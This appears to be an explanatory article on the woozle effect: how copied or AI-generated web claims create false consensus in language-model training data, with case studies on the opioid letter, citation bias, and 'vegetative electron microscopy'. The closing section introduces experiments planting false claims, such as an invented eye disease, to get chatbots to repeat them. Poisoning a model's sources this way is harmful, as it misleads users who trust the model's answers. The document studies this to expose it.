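# The woozle effect in web-scale training corpora: how repeated unsourced claims and AI-generated text come to look like consensus

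## What the woozle effect is and how web text becomes training data

The woozle effect occurs when a poorly supported claim gains credibility because many sources repeat it, although all the repetitions trace back to one weak origin or to none. Social scientists named the effect, but it can arise in any field where authors cite one another, because a reader who counts citations can mistake repeated borrowing for independent evidence. The same worry now applies to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because developers train them mostly on web text. Much of that text is copied, and language models write a growing share of it.

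The name comes from "In Which Pooh and Piglet Go Hunting and Nearly Catch a Woozle", the third chapter of A. A. Milne's *Winnie-the-Pooh* (1926). Pooh and Piglet track an imaginary animal around a clump of trees and grow alarmed as the prints of a second, a third and a fourth animal appear. Christopher Robin, who has been watching, tells Pooh how often he has gone round. Pooh then fits his paw into one of the prints and realizes that he and Piglet have been following their own tracks.

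Psychologists were using the image by 1953, but Beverly Houghton seems to have coined the exact term in a paper on research into the abuse of women, which she gave to the American Society of Criminology in November 1979. Wiktionary's *Woozle effect* traces this history and reproduces the passage in which the sociologist Richard Gelles explained the term a year later. His example was his own 1974 finding that 55 percent of the families in his sample had experienced violence between the spouses. Gelles wrote that an investigator may attach qualifications to such a finding, and a second investigator then cites the figure without them, as he said his colleague Murray Straus had done. Others cite both publications, and "the qualified data gain the status of generalizable 'truth.'"

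The lost qualification mattered because the sample was small and, according to the reference publisher EBSCO, leaned on police arrest records, where violence between spouses was more likely to turn up. Later scholars used the figure as evidence of violence in more than half of all marriages. No one had to lie for a reader at the last step to see two publications that agreed but relied on the same set of interviews. This is apparent consensus, in which many texts share a claim because their writers copied one another rather than each checking it.

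In the strict sense, a woozle needs a real source that does not show what people cite it for. A standard example is a short 1980 letter on opioid addiction, cited hundreds of times for more than it had found. A looser sense also includes claims with no source at all, such as an invented figure or a phrase garbled by a machine. This sense suits the web better, because web pages often cite nothing. A sceptic can open the source of a strict woozle and see the mismatch, which is impossible when a claim has no source.

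### Why copies are not evidence

A claim with a 1% chance of being true before anyone reports it has odds of 1 to 99. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, a report that is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false multiplies those odds by three. One report therefore raises them to 3 to 99, a probability of about 3%. Five independent reports, each from a source that reached the claim through its own evidence, multiply the original odds by 3⁵ = 243, which raises them to 243 to 99, or about 71%.

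If four of the five reports are copies of the first, those four don't change the odds that the claim is true. Once the first report exists, copies of it are equally likely to appear whether the claim is true or false.

| Number of reports | Chance the claim is true, if all are independent | Chance the claim is true, if the rest copy the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 2.9% |
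| 3 | 21.4% | 2.9% |
| 4 | 45.0% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 71.1% | 2.9% |

This calculation assumes that the first report carried some information. If its author would have written the same thing whether or not the claim was true, the first factor is also one, and the claim's probability stays at 1% after five hundred copies. A reader who mistakes five of these pages for independent reports, each worth a factor of three, would still put the probability at 71%.

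Most real sources fall between independence and copying. A journalist may rely on an earlier article and also call one expert. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much evidence such partly dependent reports provide. In their model, a hidden fact is either 0 or 1, two sources each issue three reports on it, and each report is right 65% of the time. When the errors in one source's reports are unrelated, three agreeing reports count as three independent reports. They count as 1.70 at a correlation of 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6, and one at full correlation.

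Discounting too heavily is also an error. Shao and colleagues told language models to count each source only once. In the 744 test cases where the reports erred independently, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction every time, and their answers were further from the correct probability than without it. The right discount depends on how far the reports share their errors, which the experimenters stated in the prompt but web pages rarely do.

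Psychologists have long found that people judge statements they have seen before to be truer than new ones, a tendency called the illusory truth effect. In the usual experiment, participants read a set of ambiguous statements and later rate the truth of a mix of old and new ones. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* describes the effect as robust from age 5 to age 80 and seemingly unaffected by the statement's source.

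### From web page to training text

A pretraining corpus is the large body of text on which a language model first learns to predict the next word. Its usual raw material is Common Crawl, a nonprofit's free archive of web pages going back to 2008. Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024) stresses that the archive is neither the whole web nor a representative sample of it. The crawler favours domains that many other sites link to, English dominates, and some large sites block it. Common Crawl also deliberately leaves its pages uncurated so that researchers can study whatever is there, which means developers have to clean the text themselves before training on it.

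The main steps of that cleaning have been stable for some years. *OLMo* (2024), the report on an early fully open model, lists filtering by language, quality and content, then deduplication (the removal of identical or nearly identical documents), then mixing with other sources. Its successor, *Olmo 3* (2025), gives figures for each stage. The developers extracted the readable text from 104 Common Crawl snapshots, up to the end of 2024, which produced 252.6 billion documents. Simple rules to remove spam, adult sites, foreign languages and garbled or very short pages cut these to 38.8 billion, and deduplication cut them to 9.7 billion. A classifier then scored each document for quality, and the developers drew more heavily on the higher-scoring documents when they mixed the web text with scientific papers, computer code and other material. Web pages supply 76% of the final mix of 5.9 trillion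 tokens, the words and word pieces that a model reads.

Exact copies made up 67% of the filtered pool. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports similar duplication, with only 41.4 billion unique documents among the 184.9 billion crawled. Crawlers fetch the same page repeatedly, so neither figure means that most claims on the web are copied. But deduplication compares text, so a document that retells a false claim in different words counts as new. Some plain copies also get through. The training data for *OPEN-1B* (2026), a small open model, is about 80% web text and combines two public corpora without removing the near-duplicates they shared.

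*Olmo 3* also cites earlier research in which the number of copies of a document was a weak sign of its quality. That may well be true of documents, because people copy good pages more than bad ones. But treating the number of copies of a single claim as a sign that it is true would be the mistake in the table above.

Along the way, web text loses its provenance, the record of where a text or claim came from and what it was copied from. *CORTEX* (2026) compares pipelines and lists four well-known ones, FineWeb, DCLM, C4 and Nemotron-CC, as extracting no metadata, a category that includes the publication date. The *Olmo 3* pipeline keeps the page with the latest crawl date from each cluster of near-identical pages, which is a sensible way to get fresh text but doesn't identify the original.

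Language models are writing or editing text on a growing share of the web pages that training data comes from. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl snapshots between 2019 and August 2026. They estimated that about 24% of pages in the latest snapshot held text that a language model had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year until early 2025 and has grown by 8.1 points a year since. It is highest on the least connected sites (27.5%) and lowest on the most central ones (11.6%).

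Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) found a much lower share in the same archive, about 10% of a random sample in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026). Pew looked only at English pages and reported the share that one AI-text detector flagged, whereas Visokay and colleagues corrected for pages that detectors miss or wrongly flag. That correction is the likelier reason for the gap. The restriction to English cannot explain it, because Visokay and colleagues found AI text to be more common in English than in other languages. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, Pew found signs of AI authorship in over a third.

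An AI-written page often restates earlier pages, and so adds another text without adding an independent source, even when its claims are correct. Such pages can already enter training data. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes running much the same cleaning steps on Common Crawl data up to October 2025.

### How next-word training treats a copy

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text "to predict the likely next word in a sequence", in the words of the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then computes a penalty, or loss, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. The lower that probability, the larger the loss. The program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of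 numbers that determine its output, so that the loss would be slightly smaller next time.

Suppose a corpus contains ten sentences beginning "The bridge opened in". Nine continue with 1890, all copied from one carelessly written web page, and one continues with 1894, which its author took from the town records. If the model gives 1890 probability *p* and 1894 the rest, the total loss on that word is −9 log *p* − log(1 − *p*), which is smallest at *p* = 0.9. The loss would be the same if nine historians had found 1890 in nine separate archives, because every sentence that survives deduplication adds its own term, regardless of where its author got the date.

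A real model never learns ten sentences in isolation. It also uses the surrounding words, so it may predict one year on a gossip page and another in a local history. This context can help it tell careful writing from careless writing, but it helps less in tracing where a claim came from, because a copied claim can appear in a carefully written paragraph. Extra copies also have less and less effect, because once a model predicts a sentence almost perfectly, there is hardly any loss left to reduce. *Olmo 3* cites research in which repeating a document more than a handful of times brought rapidly diminishing returns. The 0.9 therefore shows the direction in which copies shift a model's predictions, but the size of the shift has to be measured by experiment.

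### Learned text and looked-up text

A chatbot can also repeat a claim that was not in its training data. Many chatbots now search the web while answering, a process called retrieval, and the pages they find are added to the text the model uses to write its reply. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026), a study of ChatGPT's web search, distinguishes retrieval from "parametric knowledge", meaning information stored in the model's parameters during training, and excludes kinds of questions that depend on the latter.

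Through retrieval, a chatbot can repeat AI-generated claims without having been trained on them. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT found to be sourcing data from AI-generated content* describes ChatGPT drawing on Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written entirely by the rival model Grok, whose readers can request changes but cannot edit the articles. A claim can spread this way if one page comes up in one search, whereas to spread through training it has to pass the filters and not be outweighed by everything else in the corpus on the same subject. If the page disappears, search can stop finding it, but a learned claim stays in the parameters until developers train the model further or replace it. To check which route a claim took, a tester can switch off search and ask again.

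Whichever route the claim took, the tester sees only the model's answer. "The model asserts the claim" means only that the model states it as fact when asked. "The model believes the claim" also implies a settled state behind the answer, which should show up however the question is worded. A single reply is poor evidence of that state. A model might complete a copied paragraph with its false date, yet give the right date to a user who asks directly. A model with retrieval may only be summarising a page it retrieved. Shao and colleagues likewise say that their measure of whether a model followed the counting rule "describes the answer, whatever process produced it".

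Repetition influences both people and next-word training, but this similarity does not prove that models pick up woozles in practice. Filters might catch most of them, or better text might outweigh them. Researchers have to determine case by case whether models assert a claim with one weak origin, or none, because enough copies of it reached their training data or search results, and at what point anyone could have noticed.

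## Human citation loops: the opioid letter and the amyloid papers

### Five sentences about hospital patients

In January 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a five-sentence letter titled "Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics". Hershel Jick, a doctor at Boston University, kept a database of hospital records, and his assistant Jane Porter helped with the calculations. They reviewed the files of 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. Among patients with no history of addiction, they found four reasonably well documented cases of addiction, only one of them major. Porter and Jick concluded that addiction was rare "in medical patients with no history of addiction".

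This was a narrow result. A patient who took a single dose on the ward counted as treated, and Jick later said that he had not followed anyone after they left the hospital. David Juurlink, a drug safety researcher at the University of Toronto, told CBS News that hospital databases were so limited in 1980 that there may have been more than the four reported cases. The letter provides no evidence about people who take opioids at home for months for back pain.

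The title left out both qualifications, the hospital setting and the lack of a history of addiction. This matters because reference lists print the title. Until the journal put its full archive online in 2010, anyone who wanted to read the letter's five sentences had to find the printed issue, and many who cited it may never have done so.

The Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale* collects some later citations of the letter. A 1994 paper described the patients as having cancer, although Porter and Jick had not mentioned any illness. A 1998 paper described patients with no history of drug abuse as "literally at no risk for addiction". In 2001 an author complained that doctors ignored "solid data" in favour of anecdotes, and a 2014 paper on morphine for cancer patients still referred to "Porter and Jick's study". *Time* called the letter a "landmark study". Purdue Pharma,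 which made the opioid OxyContin, trained its sales staff to say that the risk of addiction was below one percent and to cite the letter as a source.

Leung, Macdonald and colleagues (2017), in *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction*, found 608 citations of the letter up to March 2017. Two reviewers independently judged how each citing article had presented it. Of these articles, 439 (72.2%) cited the letter as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 491 (80.8%) did not mention that the patients had been in hospital. At least 322 articles, more than half of the total, must therefore have affirmed the claim without mentioning the setting, which is the step Gelles had described in his own field. For comparison, 11 other letters from the same months of the journal had a median of 11 citations.

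Citations of the letter rose sharply after OxyContin was introduced in 1995 and more than doubled in 1996. Jick gave a similar account in WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers Regrets That It Fed The Opioid Crisis*, saying that the letter was almost inconsequential when it appeared and that companies with new painkillers to sell began using it in advertisements only years later. None of them contacted him. Careless copying therefore explains only part of this woozle, since drug marketing also helped spread it.

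Leung and colleagues believe the citation pattern contributed to the North American opioid crisis by easing prescribers' fears. That is plausible, but they counted what authors wrote, not what doctors read or prescribed. The Association of Health Care Journalists makes the same objection. It says much of the blame placed on the letter is supposition, and notes that Purdue and three of its executives pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleading regulators, doctors and patients about OxyContin's risks.

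Another weakly supported idea in pain medicine was "pseudoaddiction", a term coined in 1989 for patients who seem addicted but supposedly just need more pain relief. Greene and Chambers (2015), in *Pseudoaddiction*, found that 224 articles had discussed it by 2014. Only 18 added to the idea or questioned it, all from anecdote or theory, and none tested it empirically.

### One claim in 242 papers

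The opioid letter is a simple case because a reader needs only to compare each citing article with the letter's five sentences. Most scientific claims reach a reader through several layers of papers. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), Steven Greenberg, a neurologist at Harvard Medical School, mapped all the layers for one claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many specialists accepted that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, the protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the fibres.

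He searched 766 English-language papers from the medical database PubMed that might mention the claim and found statements about it in 242, which were linked by 675 citations. He sorted the papers into those with original data on the question, reviews, experiments on animals or cultured cells, and other papers, and classified each citation as supportive, neutral or critical. A colleague checked the extracted text and citations for 17% of the papers, including all those with original data.

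Greenberg also counted citation paths, the chains a reader could follow from one paper to another through the references. Paths multiply much faster than citations. If ten papers appear one after another and each cites all the earlier ones, there are 45 citations but 1,013 paths, because any two or more of the papers form a chain. A literature can therefore look densely supported even when every chain leads back to the same experiment.

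| | Supporting the claim | Weakening or refuting it |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with original data | 4 | 6 |
| Share of the 214 citations to those ten papers | 94% | 6% |
| Citations in the whole network, by stance of the citing statement | 636 | 21 |
| Citation paths | 220,553 | 28 |

The first two rows show what Greenberg calls citation bias, the systematic neglect of papers that conflict with a claim. Three of the neglected papers came from independent laboratories, which together had examined 35 patients. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in the other seven, while a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Other authors left these results out, though no one published a rebuttal of them.

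All four supportive papers came from a single laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data without citing each other, so the claim had closer to one independent source than four. The same laboratory had also written two of the six neglected papers, which is good evidence that authors avoided those papers because of their content rather than who wrote them. Members of the laboratory never again cited one of those two, although they cited other original-data papers on beta amyloid 104 times.

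Greenberg's second distortion is amplification, the growth of support through papers that contain no data on the question. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold and the number of supportive paths grew 777-fold. Four review papers by one research group lay on 95% of all paths, compared with 8% for four papers picked at random. Animal and cell experiments added circular support. Researchers made cells or animals overproduce the protein's precursor because patients' muscles reportedly do so, and 31 of their 32 citations to original data went to the four supportive papers. Other researchers then cited these experiments as support for the claim, though none involved examining patients' muscles.

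Invention, the third, covers several ways in which citation turns something into a fact. One original paper reported that certain deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease. A later paper stated flatly that the deposits come before other damage, and cited the first as support. Greenberg followed this subclaim through 27 papers and 37 citations, and nine of the citations led to papers that contained nothing on the matter. Another form reverses the cited paper's implication. One team had found no beta amyloid or precursor protein in three of five patients, and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three papers cited this as confirmation, and within ten years those three citations had grown into 7,848 supportive paths.

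To see how much the neglect mattered, Greenberg ranked the papers using only the pattern of citations between them, much as many search engines use links to find authoritative web pages. The ten top papers all endorsed the claim. He then simulated a network in which every author who made a supportive statement also cited the equivalent critical results available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers now ranked as authorities too. This result is useful for thinking about web text because the ranking method worked as designed both times, yet could not detect that critical papers had been left out of the citations. A language model trained on these papers would likewise be exposed to about thirty supportive citations for each critical one.

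This could have happened even if few authors were dishonest. Greenberg suggests that many had never heard of the critical results, since no review article mentioned them, and that researchers rarely write again about something they looked for and did not find. He also describes the literature as a possible information cascade, in which people adopt the prevailing view despite what they know privately because agreeing has advantages, including money. He requested 27 grant proposals from the US National Institutes of Health under freedom of information rules and received nine, of which eight contained citation bias or invention. Some applicants had used the invented facts to justify their proposed research.

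Greenberg acknowledges limits to his study. He examined how people came to believe the claim but did no experiments to test whether it is true. Readers can also reasonably disagree about whether a sentence supports a claim, and he made most of those judgements alone. But the gap between 220,553 paths and 28 is too large for a few disputed sentences to explain.

### Numbers with no study behind them

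Citations of the letter and the amyloid papers can eventually be traced to data, but estimates of human trafficking often cannot be traced to any. For the Vera Institute of Justice report *Measuring Human Trafficking*, Weiner and Hala (2008) searched publications from 1990 to 2006 and found 45 that gave a total of 114 estimates of how common trafficking was. Only one of the 45 cited original research, and several estimates seemed to have no source at all.

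Even official figures were hard to check. The US State Department's yearly estimates varied widely, and it attributed the revisions to better methods without explaining what had improved. Its officials described the statistical procedure, but a single analyst had selected and coded the underlying reports from media and other organisations without fully documenting the work, so no one could repeat it. The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, was more careful and had two independent teams collect and code reports. But it relied on much the same kind of public reports, so using two teams could not correct errors that those reports shared.

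An estimate that spreads as a woozle can be too high, too low, or correct by luck. Weiner and Hala stress that victims are hidden and that most never come forward, so the true numbers could be larger than these estimates.

### An encyclopedia and its sources

In the examples so far, later texts cite earlier ones. Wikipedia and the press can also cite each other in a circle, so that the source given for a claim is a copy of the claim itself. The cartoonist Randall Munroe named this "citogenesis" in 2011.

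In July 2008 Dylan Breves, a seventeen-year-old from New York, edited the Wikipedia article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that it was also known as the Brazilian aardvark. He had invented the name after he and his brother mistook some coatis for aardvarks on a trip to Brazil, and he added it "sort of as a joke", he told Eric Randall for the *New Yorker* article *How a Raccoon Became an Aardvark* (2014). On 21 June 2010 the *Independent*, the *Daily Express*, the *Metro* and the *Daily Telegraph* all used the name in reports on exotic animals living wild in Britain. It later appeared in books published by the universities of Chicago and Cambridge. The Wikipedia article had originally given no source for the name, but it came to cite a national newspaper article that had repeated it, so anyone who checked the reference would have found apparent confirmation.

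The name stayed for six years, until editors removed it after Randall's article appeared. Repetition could arguably make a false nickname true, since an animal's nicknames are whatever people call it, but it can't change the year a product was released. In 2009 an editor gave the release year of a Casio watch as 1991, and the BBC repeated it in 2011. People who asked primary sources were repeatedly told it was 1989, but the wrong year stayed because the BBC counted as a reliable source. Editors removed it only after a television station covered the mistake in 2019, which gave them a published source for the right year.

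### What made the loops traceable

Investigators could expose these errors mainly because the papers cited their sources explicitly. Leung and colleagues could list 608 articles because each author had cited the supposed source of the claim, and Greenberg's whole network consists of such references.

When two texts agree, their dates show which one could have copied the other. Wikipedia keeps earlier versions of its articles with the time of each edit, so Randall could date the aardvark's first appearance to July 2008, two years before the newspapers used it. Dates also show when a claim began to spread quickly, as with the opioid letter and OxyContin.

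Authors' names help show whether papers that agree are independent. Without the names, the four supportive amyloid papers would look like the work of four teams that reached the same result. Names also give an investigator someone to ask, and both Jick and Breves were willing to explain what they had done.

The last requirement is that people can read the original source. Porter and Jick's letter is five sentences about hospital patients, so readers can compare what it reported with how 439 later articles described it. When the original is missing, as it is for most of the trafficking figures, an investigator can show that a claim has no visible support but not how the error began.

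People had this information but were slow to use it. The 2017 analysis of the opioid letter came 37 years after the letter, although the Association of Health Care Journalists remarks that an undergraduate could have done it in a few hours. Greenberg's analysis took much more work because software could rank the papers and find the reviews that most citation paths ran through, but he had to read the papers to learn which contained data and which had restated a guess as fact. By then, the critical results had been in print for more than a decade.

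The correction came even later and was only partial. By 2017 authors were already citing the opioid letter as reassurance much less often, so the count explained the error after it had already had most of its effect. The *New England Journal of Medicine* then added a note to the letter's web page warning that authors had "heavily and uncritically cited" it, a step that William Becker, a physician writing in the *BMJ*, called unprecedented. Readers of the 439 articles will see that note only if they follow the reference back to the letter's page.

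## "Vegetative electron microscopy": a scanning error that language models learned

There is no laboratory technique called vegetative electron microscopy. Most authors who used the phrase probably meant scanning electron microscopy, a common technique that images a sample's surface by sweeping a beam of electrons across it. The phrase has appeared in about two dozen scientific papers, and in 2025 three researchers reported that several language models produced it too. It may therefore be a woozle that passed from the web into models and then back into print. Its path is harder to trace than that of the opioid letter, because authors rarely cite a source for the name of a microscopy technique.

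### Two mistakes that produced the same words

In bacteriology, a vegetative cell is one that is growing and dividing, as opposed to a dormant spore. A 1959 article has a sentence about "the vegetative cell wall" in its left column, directly opposite the words "electron microscopy" in the right column. If software that turns a scanned page into text misses the gap between the columns, it reads straight across and joins pieces of unrelated sentences. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer in Kazakhstan who looks for fraudulent papers, suggested this as the origin of "vegetative electron microscopy", as Retraction Watch reported in *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* (2025). *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traced the scanning error to two 1950s papers in *Bacteriological Reviews*.

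The phrase can also come from confusing two Farsi words, روبشی (*robeshi*, "scanning") and رویشی (*royashi*, "vegetative"), which differ by a single dot beneath one letter. Readers raised this possibility in the comments on Retraction Watch's article, and the site published a follow-up about it the same month. Snoswell and colleagues accept that a translation error likely explains the phrase's use in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019. A reader also found it in the abstract of a 2020 paper on an Iranian journal's web page, but not in the PDF.

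No one seems to have objected publicly to the phrase until November 2022, when a pseudonymous Russian chemist pointed it out on PubPeer, a website where scientists comment on published papers. The chemist had found it in a paper on removing ibuprofen from wastewater. Magazinov searched Google Scholar and found more papers containing it, most of them by authors from Iran. By April 2025, Snoswell and colleagues had counted 22 such papers.

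### Completing the old sentences

To test whether language models had learned the phrase, Snoswell and colleagues gave them snippets of the original 1950s papers and checked whether the models continued with the nonsense term or with something sensible. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, consistently produced "vegetative electron microscopy". Two earlier models, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Google's BERT, did not. GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5, both from 2024, still made the error. The researchers published the probabilities for one version of GPT-3.5, whose 17 most likely completions all contained the phrase and were 2.2 times as likely as the next alternative.

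The change between GPT-2 and GPT-3 led the researchers to Common Crawl, the web archive that supplies most pretraining text. Google had trained BERT on Wikipedia and books, and OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users linked to. For GPT-3, OpenAI added a filtered version of Common Crawl. The researchers could compare the models this way only because OpenAI had named the archive in its GPT-3 paper, according to Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real*. They call Common Crawl the "most likely" route, and the evidence does not support a stronger claim.

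GPT-3 also had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. Larger models generally memorise more rare text, so GPT-2 might have seen the phrase without being able to reproduce it. OpenAI also trained GPT-3, unlike GPT-2, on two collections of books. BERT is a poor comparison because it learned to fill in missing words rather than continue a passage. Stefan Baack, who studies training data at the Mozilla Foundation, told Freethink that nonsense can also enter training data through smaller, more targeted sources, including research papers. How Claude 3.5 picked up the phrase is a guess by analogy, because Anthropic has not published the model's training data. With a fully open model such as Olmo 3, anyone could search the training text for the phrase.

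The completions may also show only that the models had memorised the garbled articles, not that they would use the phrase elsewhere. A tester could check by asking a model to explain the term, or by having it write a hundred descriptions of ordinary laboratory work and counting how many mention vegetative electron microscopy. Snoswell and colleagues report neither test, and their article, written for a general audience, does not give the number of snippets or trials.

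The researchers call the phrase a "digital fossil", meaning an error that AI systems preserve and reinforce until it is nearly impossible to remove. Their results support the claim that models preserve the error, since the phrase persisted across several generations, but they did not measure reinforcement. Later models may have produced the phrase because their training data included the same two scans. The researchers also suggest that the error may now be permanent, but the models that produced it span only about four years.

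No one appears to have published a retest on 2026 models. A retest would now be harder to interpret, because many web pages since February 2025 have quoted the phrase to explain the mistake. A new model might complete the snippet because it learned from those pages.

### From models back into papers

The error has fed back into language models only if a model learned the phrase, authors took it from a model, and later models learned it from their papers. The evidence is much stronger for some of these steps than for others.

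| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning software joined words from two columns | The printed pages and the text extracted from them | Shown |
| The garbled text reached GPT-3 through Common Crawl | GPT-3 produced the phrase and GPT-2 did not; OpenAI named the archive | Inferred |
| Models learned to produce the phrase | Completions of snippets from the 1950s papers | Shown for these prompts only |
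| Authors took the phrase from a model | More papers contained it in the 2020s | Inferred, with no confirmed case |
| Later models learned it from those papers | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still produced it | Inferred |

The dates give good reason to doubt that authors took the phrase from a model. The papers from 2017 and 2019 came out before GPT-3 existed. The wastewater paper appeared in 2022, and the chemist commented on it that November, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its authors therefore almost certainly did not use ChatGPT, though they could have used GPT-3 or a rewriting tool.

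Commenters on the Language Hat blog post *Vegetative Electron Microscopy* found a more telling clue in the papers themselves, many of which follow the phrase with SEM, the abbreviation for scanning electron microscopy. One paper refers to "the vegetative electron microscope (SEM)" and gives the model number of a Philips instrument. An author who had picked up the phrase from the garbled 1959 text would have no reason to add the S. A mistranslation easily explains it, because the author would have known the English abbreviation and written the full name in Farsi. This evidence comes from a comment thread, not a systematic count, but anyone can check it in the papers.

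The scanning error could be a coincidence, so its existence is only weak evidence that it influenced the Iranian papers. The 1959 article comes up in a Google search for the phrase, which is probably how Magazinov found it, and someone who searches for an odd phrase already in use has a fair chance of finding a scanning error that matches it. Among millions of scanned pages, many pairs of common words must meet across a column gap, and bacteriologists of the 1950s often discussed vegetative cells and electron microscopes in the same article.

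The scanning error could still have reinforced the spelling error. One Language Hat reader imagined an overworked translator who doubts the phrase, searches for it and finds the 1959 article. Without opening the page, the translator would take the scanning error as independent confirmation of the spelling error. A language model used for translation might also be less likely to correct the spelling error if it had already learned the phrase. Both accounts are plausible, but no one has tied either to a particular paper.

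Fraud could also have spread the phrase without a language model. Retraction Watch describes it as a "fingerprint", an oddity that suggests a paper came from a paper mill. Paper mills are businesses that sell fake papers or places on their author lists. If a mill reuses its text, one mistranslation can reach many papers. Nicholas Wise, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, matched the wastewater paper to a Farsi advertisement on the messaging service Telegram that offered authorship for sale.

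Odd wording was already a known sign of such papers. *Tortured phrases* (2021) described nonsensical wording in established journals more than a year before ChatGPT, and named language models as a suspected source while acknowledging that it had no definitive proof. A well-known example is "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence", which results from replacing words with synonyms to get past plagiarism software. Synonym replacement doesn't explain "vegetative electron microscopy", because "vegetative" is not a synonym of "scanning" in English.

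*Fishy Text in Research Articles* describes a similar puzzle but does not establish its cause. *Parazacco spilurus*, the scientific name of a fish called the predaceous chub, turned up in unrelated papers from Springer Nature, Elsevier and Frontiers. One likely explanation is a fault in Chinese-to-English translation software, since the name also appears in a machine-translated abstract published beside its Chinese original. If so, the same error could appear in many papers without their authors copying one another.

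Accounts of the microscopy case can themselves give an impression of consensus. Freethink wrote that the researchers had "seemingly proven" Magazinov's theory. *Incident 1044* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, more cautiously describes the link to training data as reported or alleged. It lists two reports, one from Retraction Watch and one by Snoswell and colleagues. Together, these sources contain only one test of the models, by one team.

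### Retraction, defence and correction

Springer Nature retracted the wastewater paper in 2024 after an investigation found problems in a number of articles, including compromised peer review, irrelevant references and nonstandard phrases. Snoswell and colleagues describe the retraction as contested. When Retraction Watch reported on the case in February 2025, no other paper containing the phrase had been retracted. The publisher MDPI had instead corrected an article that shared an author with the wastewater paper. It changed "vegetative" to "scanning", replaced "extracellular cells" with "extracellular membrane", and removed irrelevant citations.

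Elsevier at first defended the phrase, which appeared in a 2024 review of uses for agricultural waste, in a sentence about cellulose that bacteria had made from date syrup. A spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the journal's editor-in-chief considered it a short way of saying "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". Magazinov replied with a crude joke that bacterial cellulose was now a vegetative structure. A Language Hat reader found that the sentence summarised a 2011 study that used scanning electron microscopy. The review had cited a real source for a technique that the source did not mention, as in a strict woozle. Elsevier later issued a correction, according to Snoswell and colleagues.

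Some of this inconsistency is reasonable. If researchers did the work and a translator got one word wrong, a correction is enough, whereas a paper from a paper mill should be retracted even if its wording is perfect. An editor cannot tell from the phrase alone which kind of paper it is. Elsevier's first response was worse than either a correction or a retraction, because it gave a nonsense term an official definition. For a writer or a model that came across it, that definition would have supported the phrase more strongly than the scanned pages did.

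### The problem with a keyword filter

Developers could remove every document containing "vegetative electron microscopy" before training. Snoswell and colleagues point out that this filter would also delete their own article about the error. It would also delete Retraction Watch's reports and any correction notice that quotes the wrong term. A model trained on the remaining text would be less likely to produce the phrase, but it would have no information that the phrase was a mistake. If a user pasted in one of the 22 papers, the model could recognize the error only from its general knowledge of microscopes.

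A narrower filter could remove only the two scanned articles, but that would discard two legitimate papers because of a fault in their digital copies. Rescanning them with the columns in the right order would fix the error at its source and keep both papers. But older Common Crawl snapshots would still contain the garbled text, and rescanning would not affect papers in which the phrase came from Farsi.

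Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist, has added the phrase to his Problematic Paper Screener, which checks 130 million research articles every week for known signs of fraud and misuse of AI. The program only flags papers, so a person can read each one and dismiss an article that quotes the phrase to criticise it. People usually don't review the pages that a filter deletes from a corpus of billions of documents, so the filter may also remove pages that criticise the phrase.

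Both approaches require someone to have noticed the error first. So does the snippet test, because the tester must know which words to look for. This phrase was easy to notice because it makes no sense to anyone who knows electron microscopes. If scanning software had joined the wrong date to an event or the wrong dose to a drug, the sentence could have looked normal. Shing-hon Lau, who manages an AI security team at Carnegie Mellon University, told Freethink that something similar could happen with computer code. A model could learn flawed code that no one had recognised as a mistake, then repeat the security weakness in programs it helped to write.

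## Planted claims: a fake disease and the Pravda news network

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" arose by accident, so investigators had to start from the finished papers and guess how it had reached them. A planted claim is easier to trace, because whoever planted it knows its origin, its date and every early copy. Researchers have planted claims about an invented eye disease and about dozens of invented products, places and technical terms. In these experiments, a handful of web pages, sometimes only one, was enough to get a false claim into chatbots' answers. A network of pro-Kremlin news sites, by contrast, has published millions of articles, and researchers disagree about whether it has had much effect on chatbots.

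### A disease with two blog posts and two preprints

Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* describes bixonimania as a made-up condition that supposedly causes sore, itchy eyes after too much screen time. Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the Swedish research organisation Chalmers Industriteknik invented it with her team to see whether chatbots would recognise it as fake. They published two posts on the blogging site Medium in March 2024. In April and May they added two papers to a preprint server, where scientists post studies that have not been peer reviewed.

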